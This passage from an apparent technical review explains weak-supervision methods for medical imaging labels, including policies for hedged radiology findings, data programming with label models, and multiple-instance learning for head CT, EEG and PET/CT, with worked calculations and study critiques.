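A policy's possible effect also depends on how many labels it changes. Under the ones policy, hedged mentions would make up 65 percent of the positive labels for consolidation and 50 percent for atelectasis, but only 11 percent for pleural effusion. As one would expect, the five scores for effusion are within 0.008 of each other.

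*Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2019) provides a partial check, with results on the same 200 studies from networks that a second team trained under three of the policies. Ones again did best on atelectasis, scoring 0.800 against 0.768 for ignoring and 0.745 for zeros. On consolidation, ignoring scored 0.915, while zeros and ones tied at 0.882. The atelectasis result seems fairly robust for Stanford's reports, but the advantage of zeros over ones on consolidation does not.

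### Softer targets

Pham and colleagues then replaced the hard targets with softer ones, a technique called label smoothing, which is meant to keep a network from becoming too confident about labels that could be wrong. Each uncertain label became a random number, between 0.55 and 0.85 in the version that had used ones and between 0 and 0.3 in the version that had used zeros.

Smoothing raised the mean AUROC over the five findings from 0.860 to 0.874 for ones and from 0.858 to 0.871 for zeros. With ones, most of the improvement came from enlarged heart, which rose from 0.780 to 0.834, while consolidation fell slightly. With zeros, consolidation gained the most, rising from 0.882 to 0.920.

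The team also tried conditional training, in which the network first learns a specific finding, such as edema, only from films where the broader findings above it are present. Combining this with smoothed ones gave 0.894. The paper's final system reached 0.940, but it averaged six networks, so that score doesn't measure the benefit of smoothing.

The two ranges have midpoints of about 0.70 and 0.15. They can't both be close to the true share of positives among the hedged films, yet the two versions scored almost the same. Perhaps avoiding the extremes mattered more than choosing the right probability, or perhaps 200 studies are too few to show the difference. Pham and colleagues chose the ranges by trial and acknowledge having no clear justification for them.

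### From phrases to probabilities

A single range for all hedges treats "less likely pneumonia" and "most likely pneumonia" alike. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) assigned a separate probability to each hedged statement. Their 1,473 reports from MIMIC-CXR contained 2,066 hedged mentions. Asking experts to put a number on each phrase had proved unreliable in earlier work, so they gave language models the easier task of judging which of two sentences expresses more certainty that the finding is present.

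They first collected the 42 most common hedges. "Or" was the most frequent with 373 uses, followed by "likely" with 239 and "may" with 215, which suggests that lists of alternatives are a large part of hedging. Four language models (versions of Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and MedGemma) then compared every pair of phrases ten times, each time in different example sentences, for a total of 8,610 comparisons per model. TrueSkill, a rating system from competitive gaming, turned the results into a score for each phrase. A phrase gains points when it wins a comparison, and gains more if the win was unexpected.

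To place a new sentence, the models compare it with phrases of similar rank until its position settles. Its score $\mu$ then becomes a probability through a sigmoid curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\mu - \mu_0)}}$$

Two radiologists set the constants by estimating probabilities for ten example sentences with the lowest-ranked phrase, "less likely", and ten with the highest, "most likely". Their estimates averaged 0.170 and 0.839, which gives $\alpha = 0.089$ and $\mu_0 = 24.89$.

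The 2,066 hedged mentions averaged 0.459 and ranged from 0.102 to 0.892. Hedged mentions of pneumonia alone covered nearly that whole range, with an average of 0.423. If these numbers are roughly right, zero and one are both poor targets for a typical hedge, and even one well-chosen number per finding would lose a lot of information.

The evidence for the order of the phrases is decent. Six doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases, and on average they agreed with the ranking on 78 percent of them. The probabilities are less secure, because only the two ends of the scale come from human estimates and the shape of the curve determines the values in between. Those estimates also describe what readers think a phrase means, and nobody checked how often the finding was visible on the film when a radiologist used the phrase.

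The comparisons also replaced the name of the finding with a placeholder, to keep the judgments neutral. Because of this, if Irvin and colleagues are right that "possible" before "atelectasis" usually means "present", the method will tend to miss that. Rabaey and colleagues suggest using their probabilities to train image classifiers but did not train one, so it is unknown whether the finer targets produce a better image model than a flat 0.6 would.

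### A study where the choice made no difference

Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, compared the two simplest policies for handling uncertain findings on X-rays of body parts other than the chest. They used X-rays of 1,170 clavicles, 3,755 elbows and 1,978 thumbs from a German hospital, and had GPT-4o mark each finding in the reports as true, false or uncertain. For each body part, they trained one image model with "uncertain" counted as true and another with it counted as false.

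The results were almost identical. The mean AUROC with "uncertain as true" was 0.80 for clavicles, 0.80 for elbows and 0.76 for thumbs, compared with 0.81, 0.80 and 0.78 for the alternative. The difference was not significant for any finding, either at the same hospital or on 300 films per body part from a second hospital.

One reason could be that the two sets of labels hardly differed. Only 42 of more than 24,000 clavicle labels used to develop the models were uncertain, and the share of uncertain labels was below 0.6 percent for elbows and thumbs. Both training sets had 379 positives for clavicle fractures, so the clavicle films provide almost no evidence about the policies.

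The elbows and thumbs are a better test than those percentages suggest, because most of the labels are easy negatives and the hedges were concentrated on fractures. Counting "uncertain" as true raised the number of elbow fractures in the training set by a third, from 379 to 505, and the number of thumb fractures from 197 to 269. Even so, the AUROC for fractures differed by only 0.01 between the two labelings, at 0.87 against 0.88 for the elbow and 0.70 against 0.71 for the thumb.

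GPT-4o also missed many hedges. A manual check of the first hospital's test reports found uncertain labels in 125 of them, and GPT-4o had flagged only 71. If it missed a similar share in the training reports, both models were trained on the same firm label for over two fifths of the hedged reports, which would make the policies look more alike than they are. A newer language model might catch more hedges.

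The hedges that GPT-4o did catch varied in strength, because the prompt told it to mark a finding as uncertain for "most likely" as well as for "cannot be ruled out". If about half of these findings are present, counting them all as true adds about as many wrong labels as counting them all as false. The two models could then score equally well because both policies do equal damage, rather than because the models tolerate label errors. A third model, trained without the uncertain labels or with soft targets, would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

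The test labels have a related weakness. A medical student, supervised by a radiologist, corrected them against the reports and used follow-up images to settle the uncertain ones. The follow-up images give the hedged cases better labels than the reports could. For all other cases, though, the scores measure how well a model predicts the report, so a model can become less accurate about the image without its score falling.

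If counting every hedged statement as true raised the model's probabilities overall, AUROC would not show it either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that their models tolerate a modest amount of label uncertainty, but they acknowledge that the study may have lacked the statistical power to find a difference. Their conclusion seems reasonable for elbow and thumb fractures. Applying it to consolidation in CheXpert would be risky, because counting every hedge as true would nearly triple the number of positive labels.

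## Combining several labeling rules: cross-modal data programming

The CheXpert labeler runs its rules in a fixed order that Irvin and colleagues worked out by hand, and the first match decides the label. A clinician who needs labels for a new task can write a dozen rough rules in a day, but they will sometimes contradict each other, and the clinician can't be sure which to trust. *Accelerating Machine Learning with Training Data Management* (Ratner, 2019) describes a method called data programming, which estimates each rule's accuracy from the labels the rules assign. Dunnmon and colleagues adapted it to pairs of reports and images.

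### A table of votes

Each rule is a short Python function that reads a report and votes abnormal (1), votes normal (−1) or abstains (0). Some rules look for everyday words that suggest a normal result, and others look up terms in a medical vocabulary. A few use only the form of the report, since short reports tend to describe normal cases. Running $m$ rules over $n$ reports fills a table $\Lambda$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. With three rules and three invented chest X-ray reports, it could look like this:

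| Report | Contains "pneumo" | Contains "lungs are clear" | Under ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No pneumothorax. Lungs are clear." | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Small right pneumothorax." | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A long description of a large effusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote correctly labels the first report normal, although the "pneumo" rule is wrong about it. The vote on the second report ties, and the third report gets no label. Coverage, the share of reports on which at least one rule votes, is two thirds.

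The clinicians in the study tuned their rules on a development set of 200 labeled reports per task. Dunnmon and colleagues explain in their 2019 preprint that the clinicians compared the combined labels with the known ones and revised the rules until further changes brought little improvement. The method therefore still needs hand labels, but only a few hundred.

### Weighing the votes

The label model replaces the majority vote with a probability. In the simplest version that Ratner describes, rule $j$ votes on a share $\beta_j$ of cases. When it votes, it is right with probability $\alpha_j$, whatever the true label $Y$ is:

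$$P(\lambda_j \mid Y) = \begin{cases} \beta_j\,\alpha_j & \text{if } \lambda_j = Y \\ \beta_j\,(1-\alpha_j) & \text{if } \lambda_j = -Y \\ 1-\beta_j & \text{if } \lambda_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

This version also assumes that the rules make mistakes independently given the true label. The probability of a row of votes is then the product of these terms.

Suppose three rules with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 vote yes, no and no on whether a patient has bleeding in the brain, and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the answer is yes, the first rule is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If the answer is no, the first rule is wrong and the others are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. (The $\beta$ terms are the same in both cases and cancel.) Therefore

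$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{yes, no, no}) = \frac{0.108}{0.108 + 0.042} = 0.72$$

The majority vote is no, but yes is more likely. Taking logarithms shows why:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid \lambda)}{P(Y=-1 \mid \lambda)} = \log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=-1)} + \sum_j \lambda_j \log\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}$$

Each vote adds or subtracts a weight that depends on the rule's accuracy, and an abstention adds nothing. The weights here are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so the first rule outweighs the other two combined. If all the rules were equally accurate and better than chance, their weights would be equal, and with even prior odds the label model would always favor the majority label.

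The first term on the right is the prior odds, which can change the answer. In the chest X-ray data that Dunnmon and colleagues used, 80 percent of cases were abnormal, so the prior odds would be 4 to 1 and the same three votes would give a probability of 0.91. For a finding present in one case in ten, they would give 0.22.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

The example took the accuracies as given, but in practice the label model has to estimate them. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ (all the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values) that make the observed table of votes most probable:

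$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \left( -\log \sum_{Y} p_\theta(Y, \Lambda) \right)$$

The sum runs over every possible set of true labels because the real ones are unknown. If no rule abstains, the accuracies in the example imply that the pattern yes, no, no should occur in 7.5 percent of reports (0.5 × 0.108 + 0.5 × 0.042 = 0.075). If it occurs much more often than that, the fitting procedure changes the accuracies to better match the observed frequencies. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes the open-source software that does this fitting.

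With three rules, we can recover the accuracies by hand. Assume balanced classes, no abstentions, independent mistakes and rules that are equally accurate on positive and negative cases. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\lambda_i = \lambda_j) = \alpha_i\alpha_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)$$

Let $e_j = 2\alpha_j - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin flip. Doubling the agreement rate between rules $i$ and $j$ and subtracting 1 gives the product $e_i e_j$.

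Suppose we run the three rules and count how often each pair agrees. Rules 1 and 2 agree on 66 percent of reports, rules 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and rules 2 and 3 on 54 percent. The three products are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everything except $e_1$:

$$e_1^2 = \frac{(e_1 e_2)(e_1 e_3)}{e_2 e_3} = \frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08} = 0.64$$

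So $e_1$ is 0.8 and the first rule's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.32 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives $e_2 = 0.4$ and $e_3 = 0.2$, which correspond to accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6. These are the accuracies from the first example, recovered without true labels.

The square root could also be −0.8. The accuracies would then be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the rules would agree with each other exactly as often. We can't tell good rules from equally bad ones by agreement alone, so Dunnmon and colleagues assume that most of the rules do better than chance.

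The calculation also needs many reports. With 200, the standard error of the 54 percent agreement rate is about 3.5 percentage points, almost as large as the rate's distance from 50 percent, so the estimates would be nearly useless. With 50,000, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, and the estimate of the first rule's accuracy has an error of about one percentage point. This is one reason additional unlabeled reports are useful even if the rules stay the same.

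### Rules that repeat each other

The calculation fails badly if rules share their mistakes. Suppose rule 3 is a copy of rule 2, perhaps because both look for the same phrase with slightly different code. Rule 1 is still 90 percent accurate, and the two copies are 70 percent accurate. Rule 1 agrees with each copy on 66 percent of reports, and the copies always agree with each other. The same steps now give

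$$e_1^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{1} = 0.1024$$

so $e_1$ is 0.32 and rule 1 appears to be only 66 percent accurate. For the copies, $e$ is 0.32 / 0.32 = 1, so they appear to be perfect. If rule 1 votes yes and the copies vote no, the label model gives yes a probability of zero. Counting the copies as one rule with an accuracy of 0.7 would have given yes a probability of 0.79.

Real rules usually overlap less than this, but the model still overestimates the accuracy of rules that make the same mistakes and underestimates that of a good independent rule. In a fuller version of the model, Ratner adds a term for each pair of linked rules, so that the rules can agree often for reasons unrelated to the truth. Users can declare these pairs, or the software can search for them in the votes. The fuller version also allows a rule to have different accuracies on positive and negative cases, which suits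 rules like "pneumo".

A term for linked pairs can't correct mistakes in the report itself, because all the rules use the same report. Suppose the report label matches the image label in 90 percent of cases, and a rule recovers the report label correctly 90 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the rule's vote matches the image label in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of cases. But comparing the rule with other rules would still give an accuracy of 0.9, because the label model estimates how well the rules recover the report label and has no information about how well the report describes the image.

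### From votes to an image model

The label model gives each case $i$ a probability $q^{(i)}$ of being positive. The researchers then train the target model with what they call a noise-aware loss, which weights the penalty for each possible answer by its probability:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i \left[\, q^{(i)}\, \ell\left(f(x_t^{(i)}; w),\, 1\right) + \left(1 - q^{(i)}\right) \ell\left(f(x_t^{(i)}; w),\, -1\right) \right]$$

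With cross-entropy, this is the same as training on $q^{(i)}$ as a soft target, like those for hedged statements. The case with votes of yes, no and no gets a target of 0.72.

The third report in the invented table still has no label, because every rule abstained on it. Dunnmon and colleagues fill such gaps with an optional LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence of words. They train it to predict the label model's probabilities from a report's full text. It can learn other words that tend to occur in abnormal reports, much as CheXbert learned to label some phrases that its rules had missed. They then run the network on every training report, including those the rules voted on, and use its output in place of $q$.

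Cross-modal data programming trains the text network only if either the label model's coverage or its AUROC on the development set is below 90 percent. Both X-ray tasks met that condition, but the head CT and brain-wave tasks did not.

### Four tasks

Dunnmon and colleagues tested the method on four yes-or-no questions. They divided the brain-wave recordings, which are electroencephalograms (EEGs) from children, into 12-second clips.

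| Task | Rules | Training set, full / tenth | Test set and who labeled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: abnormal? | 20 | 50,000 / 5,000 | 533 images, two radiologists in consensus |
| Knee X-ray: abnormal? | 18 | 30,000 / 3,000 | 356 exams, one radiologist |
| Head CT: bleeding? | 7 | 4,000 / 400 | 170 scans at a time, two radiology fellows in consensus |
| EEG: seizure onset? | 11 | 30,000 / 3,000 | 250 clips with an onset and about 1,000 without, one neurologist |

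Writing the rules took less than eight hours of clinician time per task. A radiology fellow wrote the rules for each X-ray task with programming help from a graduate student. Six of the chest X-ray rules also worked for knee X-rays. A radiology resident wrote the head CT rules alone. A neurologist and a computer scientist wrote the EEG rules.

For each task, the team trained the same network with the same procedure on three sets of labels: hand labels for the full training set, hand labels for a random tenth of it, and rule-based labels for the full set. They trained on each set five times from different random starting points and compared the median models.

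On average, the models trained on rule-based labels came within 1.75 AUROC points (a point is 0.01) of those trained on the full hand-labeled sets, and beat those trained on a tenth of the hand labels by 10.25 points. The second comparison is more relevant for a hospital that can't afford to label more than a few thousand cases.

The results varied by task in ways the averages don't show. For chest X-rays and head CT, the rule-based models were not significantly different from the models trained on all the hand labels (p > 0.38). For knee X-rays, the rule-based model was several points better (p < 0.05). For EEG, it was not significantly different from the model trained on only a tenth of the hand labels (p > 0.25).

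An average shortfall of 1.75 points over four tasks totals 7 points. If the knee model's lead is about 3 points and offsets part of that total, the other three tasks must fall short by about 10 points combined. Most of that is probably on EEG. In the preprint, the gap between the rule-based EEG model and the one trained with full hand labels was significant at p < 0.0001. Dunnmon and colleagues note that seizure detection is hard and that children's recordings vary a lot from patient to patient. The gap may also arise because an EEG report describes a whole recording, while the hand labels give the times of possible seizures.

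The head CT comparison found no significant difference, but it could also easily have missed a real difference of a few AUROC points. Only 39 of the 340 scans with test-quality labels showed bleeding, and each test set contained half of the scans. With about 20 positives and 150 negatives, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 5 points. Averaging over five random splits helps somewhat, but the splits all draw on the same 39 positive scans.

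Adding more unlabeled cases improved the models on all four tasks, with no change to the rules. The chest X-ray model improved at about the same rate as the one given more hand labels, as the theory behind data programming predicts under certain assumptions. For head CT, models trained on rule-based labels and on hand labels performed nearly equally at every training size, so the result doesn't depend only on the comparison at 4,000 scans.

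### Where the label model and text network helped

To find out which steps mattered, Dunnmon and colleagues trained target models on labels from four sources: the majority vote, the label model, a text network trained on the majority vote's labels, and a text network trained on the label model's labels.

For the two X-ray tasks, which have the most rules and the most conflicts between them, the label model's labels scored an average of 8.5 AUROC points higher than the majority vote's on the development set. The image models trained on these labels improved much less. For knees, switching from the majority vote to the label model added 2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.15). For chest X-rays, the text network added an average of 4 points, a significant gain whichever labels it had learned from. The two chest models with a text network were only 1 point apart, so the label model made little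 difference by that stage.

For knees, by contrast, the text network added almost nothing when it had learned from the majority vote, possibly because the majority vote gave wrong labels often enough for the network to reproduce them. When it had learned from the label model, it added 4 points to the label model's 2 (p = 0.006), for a total of 6 points over the majority vote. Two tasks are too few to establish a general pattern.

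The label model helped more in an earlier radiology experiment in Ratner's thesis. An image model trained on the label model's probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.670 for one trained on a plain average of the rules' votes.

For head CT and EEG, the majority vote was enough. The rules covered every report and were already accurate, so there were few gaps or conflicts to resolve. Dunnmon and colleagues attribute this to how clinicians write. A report on a scan for bleeding nearly always addresses bleeding, in fairly standard words. But "abnormal" on a chest X-ray can mean any of dozens of conditions, and no short list of rules covers all the ways to describe them. They advise starting with a majority vote for detecting one specific condition, and expecting more from the extra modeling for general screening. That seems sensible, although the evidence comes from only two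 tasks of each type.

The text network probably also accounts for most of the difference between the paper's two versions. In the preprint, which had no text network, Dunnmon and colleagues reported that their weakly supervised models scored on average 3.75 points below models trained on the full hand-labeled sets and 8.50 points above those trained on the smaller sets. The knee model was significantly worse than the one trained with full hand labels in the preprint (p = 0.02) but significantly better in the published version. A gain of 4 points on each of two tasks would raise the average over four tasks by 2 points, which matches the drop in the average shortfall from 3.75 to 1.75 points. Other details of the training also changed, so this match could be partly a coincidence.

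### What the hand labels were

The claim that rules can match hand labeling depends on how good the hand labels were. In the head CT task, someone labeled each scan by reading its report, not by independently labeling the image. The experiment therefore compared two ways of labeling scans from the same reports. The nearly equal results are good evidence that seven rules could extract labels from these reports about as well as a person could. They don't show how either set of labels compares with labels radiologists would make from the scans, because every mistake in a report affects both sets.

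For EEG, the hand labels were marks that technicians had made during routine work to show the neurologist where a seizure might have started. The paper treats these marks as full hand labeling. But *Weak Supervision for Science and Medicine* (Dunnmon and Ré, 2020), a review of their group's work published the same year, describes such marks as having low precision and low recall, and lists a seizure model trained on them as an example of weak supervision. So the rule-based EEG model performed worse than a model that was itself trained on weak labels.

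The chest and knee labels also came from routine work, in which a single radiologist marked each exam as normal or abnormal while interpreting it. Dunnmon and Ré call such marks on chest X-rays "clinical summary codes" and describe them as a noisy signal used instead of hand labels. Presumably the same radiologist usually wrote the report, so the code is another summary of the same reading. It could even be less accurate than the report, because a single mark can't record as much as several sentences. This might be why the rule-based knee model did better than the hand-labeled one.

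The comparison is still fair, because the study tested both kinds of model on the same test sets, which had better labels than the training sets. But it compares rule-based labels with the labels a hospital already has, and a training set of 50,000 chest X-rays with careful image labels might have produced a better model than either kind of label did.

The estimates of time saved apply to a hospital without existing labels, but the hospital in this study already had the X-ray codes and the technicians' marks. Dunnmon and colleagues report a 96 percent reduction in labeling time, while Dunnmon and Ré give 93 percent for the same study and Ratner gives 97 percent. These figures compare the time spent on the rules with the time hand labeling would have taken, estimated from published reading times. At 6 minutes and 38 seconds per head CT, 4,000 scans would take about 440 hours, or eleven working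 weeks. At 12.5 minutes per EEG, 30,000 recordings would take 6,250 hours, or about three years. The paper describes each dataset as "physician-years" of labeling, which fits the EEG task much better than the head CT task, but replacing even 440 hours with eight would save a lot of time.

### Other rule writers and other hospitals

The study used one set of rules per task, so it can't show how much the results depend on who writes the rules. Dunnmon and colleagues acknowledge that rules from different radiologists would not produce identical models. A user study in Ratner's thesis suggests that the differences can be large. After a day of training, 14 people had two and a half hours to write rules for finding married couples in text. Models trained on their rules had an average F1 of 0.304, compared with 0.209 for models trained on seven hours of hand labeling, and eight of the 14 participants'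 models matched or beat those trained on hand labels. But individual scores ranged from 0.120 to 0.487, and rules written by Ratner's own research group reached 0.542. The participants with the lowest scores tended to write rules that covered few negative cases.

That study used a text task, in which the rules and the final model were applied to the same documents, and its participants were new to the software. Radiologists writing rules for familiar reports, with a programmer's help, might get better and more consistent results. Still, the study gives some reason to have two or three clinicians write rules separately, and to compare the resulting models before relying on one set of rules.

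All four datasets came from Stanford, and Dunnmon and colleagues list the lack of testing at other hospitals as a limitation. The image model might perform worse on films from different scanners and patients, as hand-labeled models also can. The rules might also fit another hospital's wording poorly, just as the CheXpert labeler lost its lead over NegBio on reports from Boston. Problems with the rules are easier to check and fix than problems with the image model. The team published the rules in a code repository, *cross modal ws demo*, so another hospital could run them on its own reports, measure their coverage and compare their votes with a few hundred hand labels before training an image model.

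## Matching one report to many slices, clips or body regions

The seven head CT rules gave each report a single label, but the model took in 32 slices per scan, and a small bleed may appear in only a few of them. Most medical records other than single X-ray films have the same problem. A knee exam has several views, children's EEG recordings at Stanford last almost two days on average, and a whole-body scan runs from the skull to the upper thighs.

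### Copying the label to every slice

The simplest solution is to give every slice the label of its scan. Suppose 10 of 100 scans show bleeding, each in 3 of its 32 slices. Those 10 scans then contribute 320 slices labeled positive, of which 290 (91 percent) show no blood, while the negative labels are all correct.

In principle, a model could still learn from these labels. Suppose it can recognize blood but can't tell a normal slice in a bleeding scan from a normal slice in a healthy one. Cross-entropy pushes its output toward the average label, as it does with hedged findings. That average is 1 for slices with blood and about 0.09 (290/3,170) for the rest, so the slices with blood would still rank highest. With only a few scans, though, a network can also lower its loss by memorizing the ten patients' heads, which fits the 290 wrong labels too.

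For their knee X-rays, Dunnmon and colleagues gave every view the label from the exam's report, trained the network on single views, and averaged its scores across each exam's views at test time. The model did particularly badly with small training sets, and they suspect this was because they combined weak labels with plain averaging.

### At least one positive slice

Multiple-instance learning avoids copying the label. It treats a scan as a bag of slices and assumes that the scan is positive if, and only if, at least one slice is. With 1 for positive and 0 for negative,

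$$Y = \max_k\, y_k$$

where $y_k$ is the unknown label of slice $k$. The network processes all the slices, merges the results into one output for the scan, and gets a penalty only for that output. The main design choice is how to merge them.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to each of three bleeding slices and 0.05 to the other 29. The average is 0.13, compared with 0.05 for a healthy scan where every slice gets 0.05. The scan with bleeding correctly scores higher, but training can bring its average close to 1 only by raising the output on normal slices too, so averaging has much the same problem as copying the label.

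Taking the maximum gives 0.9 and follows the assumption exactly. But one false alarm is enough to make a healthy scan look positive. If the network wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy slices, independently of each other, it will flag 1 − 0.99³², or 28 percent, of healthy scans. Each training step also uses only the highest-scoring slice from a scan, which early in training could be any of them.

Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each slice. The network turns slice $k$ into a list of numbers $h_k$, called a feature vector, and a small additional network gives it a relevance score $s_k$. Then

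$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_k \alpha_k h_k, \qquad p = \sigma(v^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and training sets $v$ and $b$ along with everything else. The weights $\alpha_k$ always add up to 1. If the three bleeding slices have a relevance score of 4 and the rest have 0, the three get 85 percent of the weight. Equal scores would give a plain average, and one very high score would make the scan's output depend almost entirely on that slice.

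Nobody tells the network which slices are relevant. Let $z = v^\top h + b$ be the scan's raw score and $z_k = v^\top h_k + b$ the score that slice $k$ would get alone. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_k} = \alpha_k\,(z_k - z)$$

For a positive scan, training pushes $z$ up, which raises the relevance of slices that look more like bleeding than the weighted average does. Training lowers the relevance of such slices when the scan is negative.

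The same formula explains some ways attention pooling can fail. Once one bleeding slice has nearly all the weight, $z$ is close to that slice's $z_k$, and another slice with equally clear bleeding gains almost no weight. The network can then classify the scan correctly while ignoring most of the blood. If a bleeding slice starts with a tiny weight, that weight also grows slowly, because $\alpha_k$ multiplies the slice's gradient.

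A small finding can get little weight when a scan is divided into many parts. A whole-body scan could realistically have 1,600 parts instead of 32. A single part with a relevance score of 4 would then get only 3 percent of the weight if the others scored 0. A high weight isn't evidence of disease, because the weights add up to 1 in healthy scans too. If most patients with bleeding also have a surgical drain, the network may give the drain a high weight instead of the bleeding, since the scan label fits either one.

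The assumption is sometimes false, because the report may be wrong or the evidence may lie in how several parts compare. Preparing the data can also remove the positive part. The head CT team kept only the middle 32 slices of each scan, so a scan with a bleed near the top or bottom could keep its positive label but lose every positive slice.

### Which slices the head CT model used

In *Doubly Weak Supervision of Deep Learning Models for Head CT*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) used a version of attention pooling that Ilse, Tomczak and Welling had published in 2018. They trained on 4,000 scans, with labels from seven rules applied to the scans' reports. The rules had an F1 of 0.95 against human labels on 350 reports, but the team had also used those reports to tune the rules, so the score may be too high. The image model's AUROC averaged 0.91. Four earlier studies with hand-labeled scans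 or slices had reported between 0.86 and 0.98, but on different test sets.

To check whether slices with bleeding got the highest weights, a radiologist outlined the blood in 15 scans. Of the tenth of slices with the highest weights, about three per scan, 93 percent showed bleeding, as did 83 percent of the top fifth. How impressive these figures are depends on how many slices the bleeds spanned, since a random choice would be right half the time if blood appeared in half the slices. The figures also don't measure how many slices with bleeding got little weight. In scans that the model classified as negative, the weights were nearly uniform, as one would hope when no slice stands out.

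*Extracting 2D weak labels from volume labels using multiple instance learning* also applied multiple-instance learning to head CT, but only to detect bleeds larger than 20 cubic centimeters. A round bleed of that size spans about seven 5-millimeter slices, so it is easier to detect than the three-slice bleed above.

Labels for individual slices might not have helped much. *Examination-Level Supervision for Deep Learning–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Head CT Scans* (Teneggi, Yi and Sulam, 2024) compared models trained on a label for each slice with models trained on one label per examination. Both were about equally good at identifying the slices with bleeding and at highlighting the blood within them.

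### From a two-day recording to a 12-second clip

Attention over a whole EEG recording would be much harder. The children's recordings average 43.8 hours, or about 13,000 clips of 12 seconds, and a positive report may refer to a single short seizure.

Dunnmon and colleagues therefore used a filter to choose the clips. They trained a small network on hand-labeled clips to recognize likely seizures, then ran it on the recordings whose reports the rules had labeled positive. They set the cutoff strictly enough that every clip the filter picked from the development set was a real seizure onset, though it missed 85 percent of the onsets there. With more than 36,000 recordings, they could miss that many and still have enough clips. They took the negative clips at random from recordings with no positive report. The filter was trained on the same development set, so its precision on new recordings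 was probably lower. It may also have picked obvious seizures more often than subtle ones, which could be part of the reason the EEG model did relatively poorly.

*Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) used labels that already came with times, so no search was needed. The labels were hospital staff's routine marks of possible seizures, the kind that the data programming study had treated as hand labels. Technicians make most of these marks. They are told to mark anything suspicious, but they usually mark only some of the seizures in a recording. A specialist checked 112 recordings containing 123 seizures and found that the marks had a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.45.

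This is only partly cross-modal supervision, because the staff look at the EEG itself. But they sometimes also watch a video of the patient, so they can mark a seizure that doesn't show up on the EEG.

The archive held 136,014 recordings from 12,430 patients. Saab and colleagues took positive clips from the marked times and negative clips at random from recordings without marks. Over half of the seizures were unmarked, but few of them could end up among the negatives because a random 12-second clip rarely contains a seizure. The final training sets had 25,386 clips from children and 32,596 from adults. The table compares the model with Persyst, a commercial seizure detector, and with the same network trained on about 240 clips per age group that the specialist labeled.

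| | Children, 12 s | Children, 60 s | Adults, 12 s | Adults, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, routine marks | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| F1, routine marks | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| F1, specialist's labels | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| F1, Persyst | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

Training on the routine marks gave much better results, but it used over 100 times as many clips. The comparison shows that a large archive of poor labels can outperform a small set of good ones, but not that the routine marks are as good clip for clip. Each test set had only about 50 seizure clips, so an AUROC of 0.93 has a standard error of roughly 0.025. The improvement for adults with longer clips is too large for sampling error to explain.

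Saab and colleagues suggest that adults' seizures more often start in one area of the brain and develop slowly. A longer clip is also more likely to include the seizure when the mark is a little early or late. Short clips can leave out useful evidence. For example, the 12-second model wrongly flagged a rhythmic pattern that the specialist had ruled out partly because of how it developed over a longer period, and it missed a seizure that became obvious only 25 seconds after it began.

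A later project, *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, used staff notes to label more than four million 60-second clips. Even at that scale, a model trained only to detect seizures gave more false alarms on clips with other abnormal patterns. Also training it to recognize 25 other attributes from the notes reduced false alarms on artifacts (signals that don't come from the brain).

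### From sentences to body regions

Radiologists often write where a finding is, but a single label for the whole scan discards that information. Eyuboglu, Angus and colleagues (2021) kept the locations in *Multi-task weak supervision enables anatomically-resolved abnormality detection in whole-body FDG-PET/CT*. FDG-PET/CT scans combine CT with an image of how much of a sugar-like tracer each tissue takes up, and cancer often takes up a lot. The team had 8,144 exams with reports.

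They listed 94 body regions, with smaller regions inside larger ones, and wrote search rules to find every sentence that mentions each region. A BERT model then estimated the probability that each mention described something abnormal. The model had to handle the specialty's language, because a phrase like "intense physiologic uptake" describes a normal result in the brain. Two non-experts labeled the 1,279 training sentences in 12 hours.

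For each region, the team combined the probabilities $p_i$ of all mentions of the region and its parts:

$$P(\text{region abnormal}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If the left lung gets 0.9 and the right lung 0.1, the lungs together get 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. This again applies the "at least one" assumption, now to text, and treats the mentions as independent, which can inflate the result. Ten mentions of normal parts of the chest at 0.1 each would give the chest a probability of 0.65. If a radiologist describes the same doubtful spot in both the Findings and the Impression, it counts twice.

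Still, the labels were better than those from a simpler program that searched for negating words. When both sets of labels were checked against radiologists' reading of the same reports, specificity (the share of normal regions labeled normal) rose from 66.9 to 82.2 percent and sensitivity from 83.3 to 87.0 percent.

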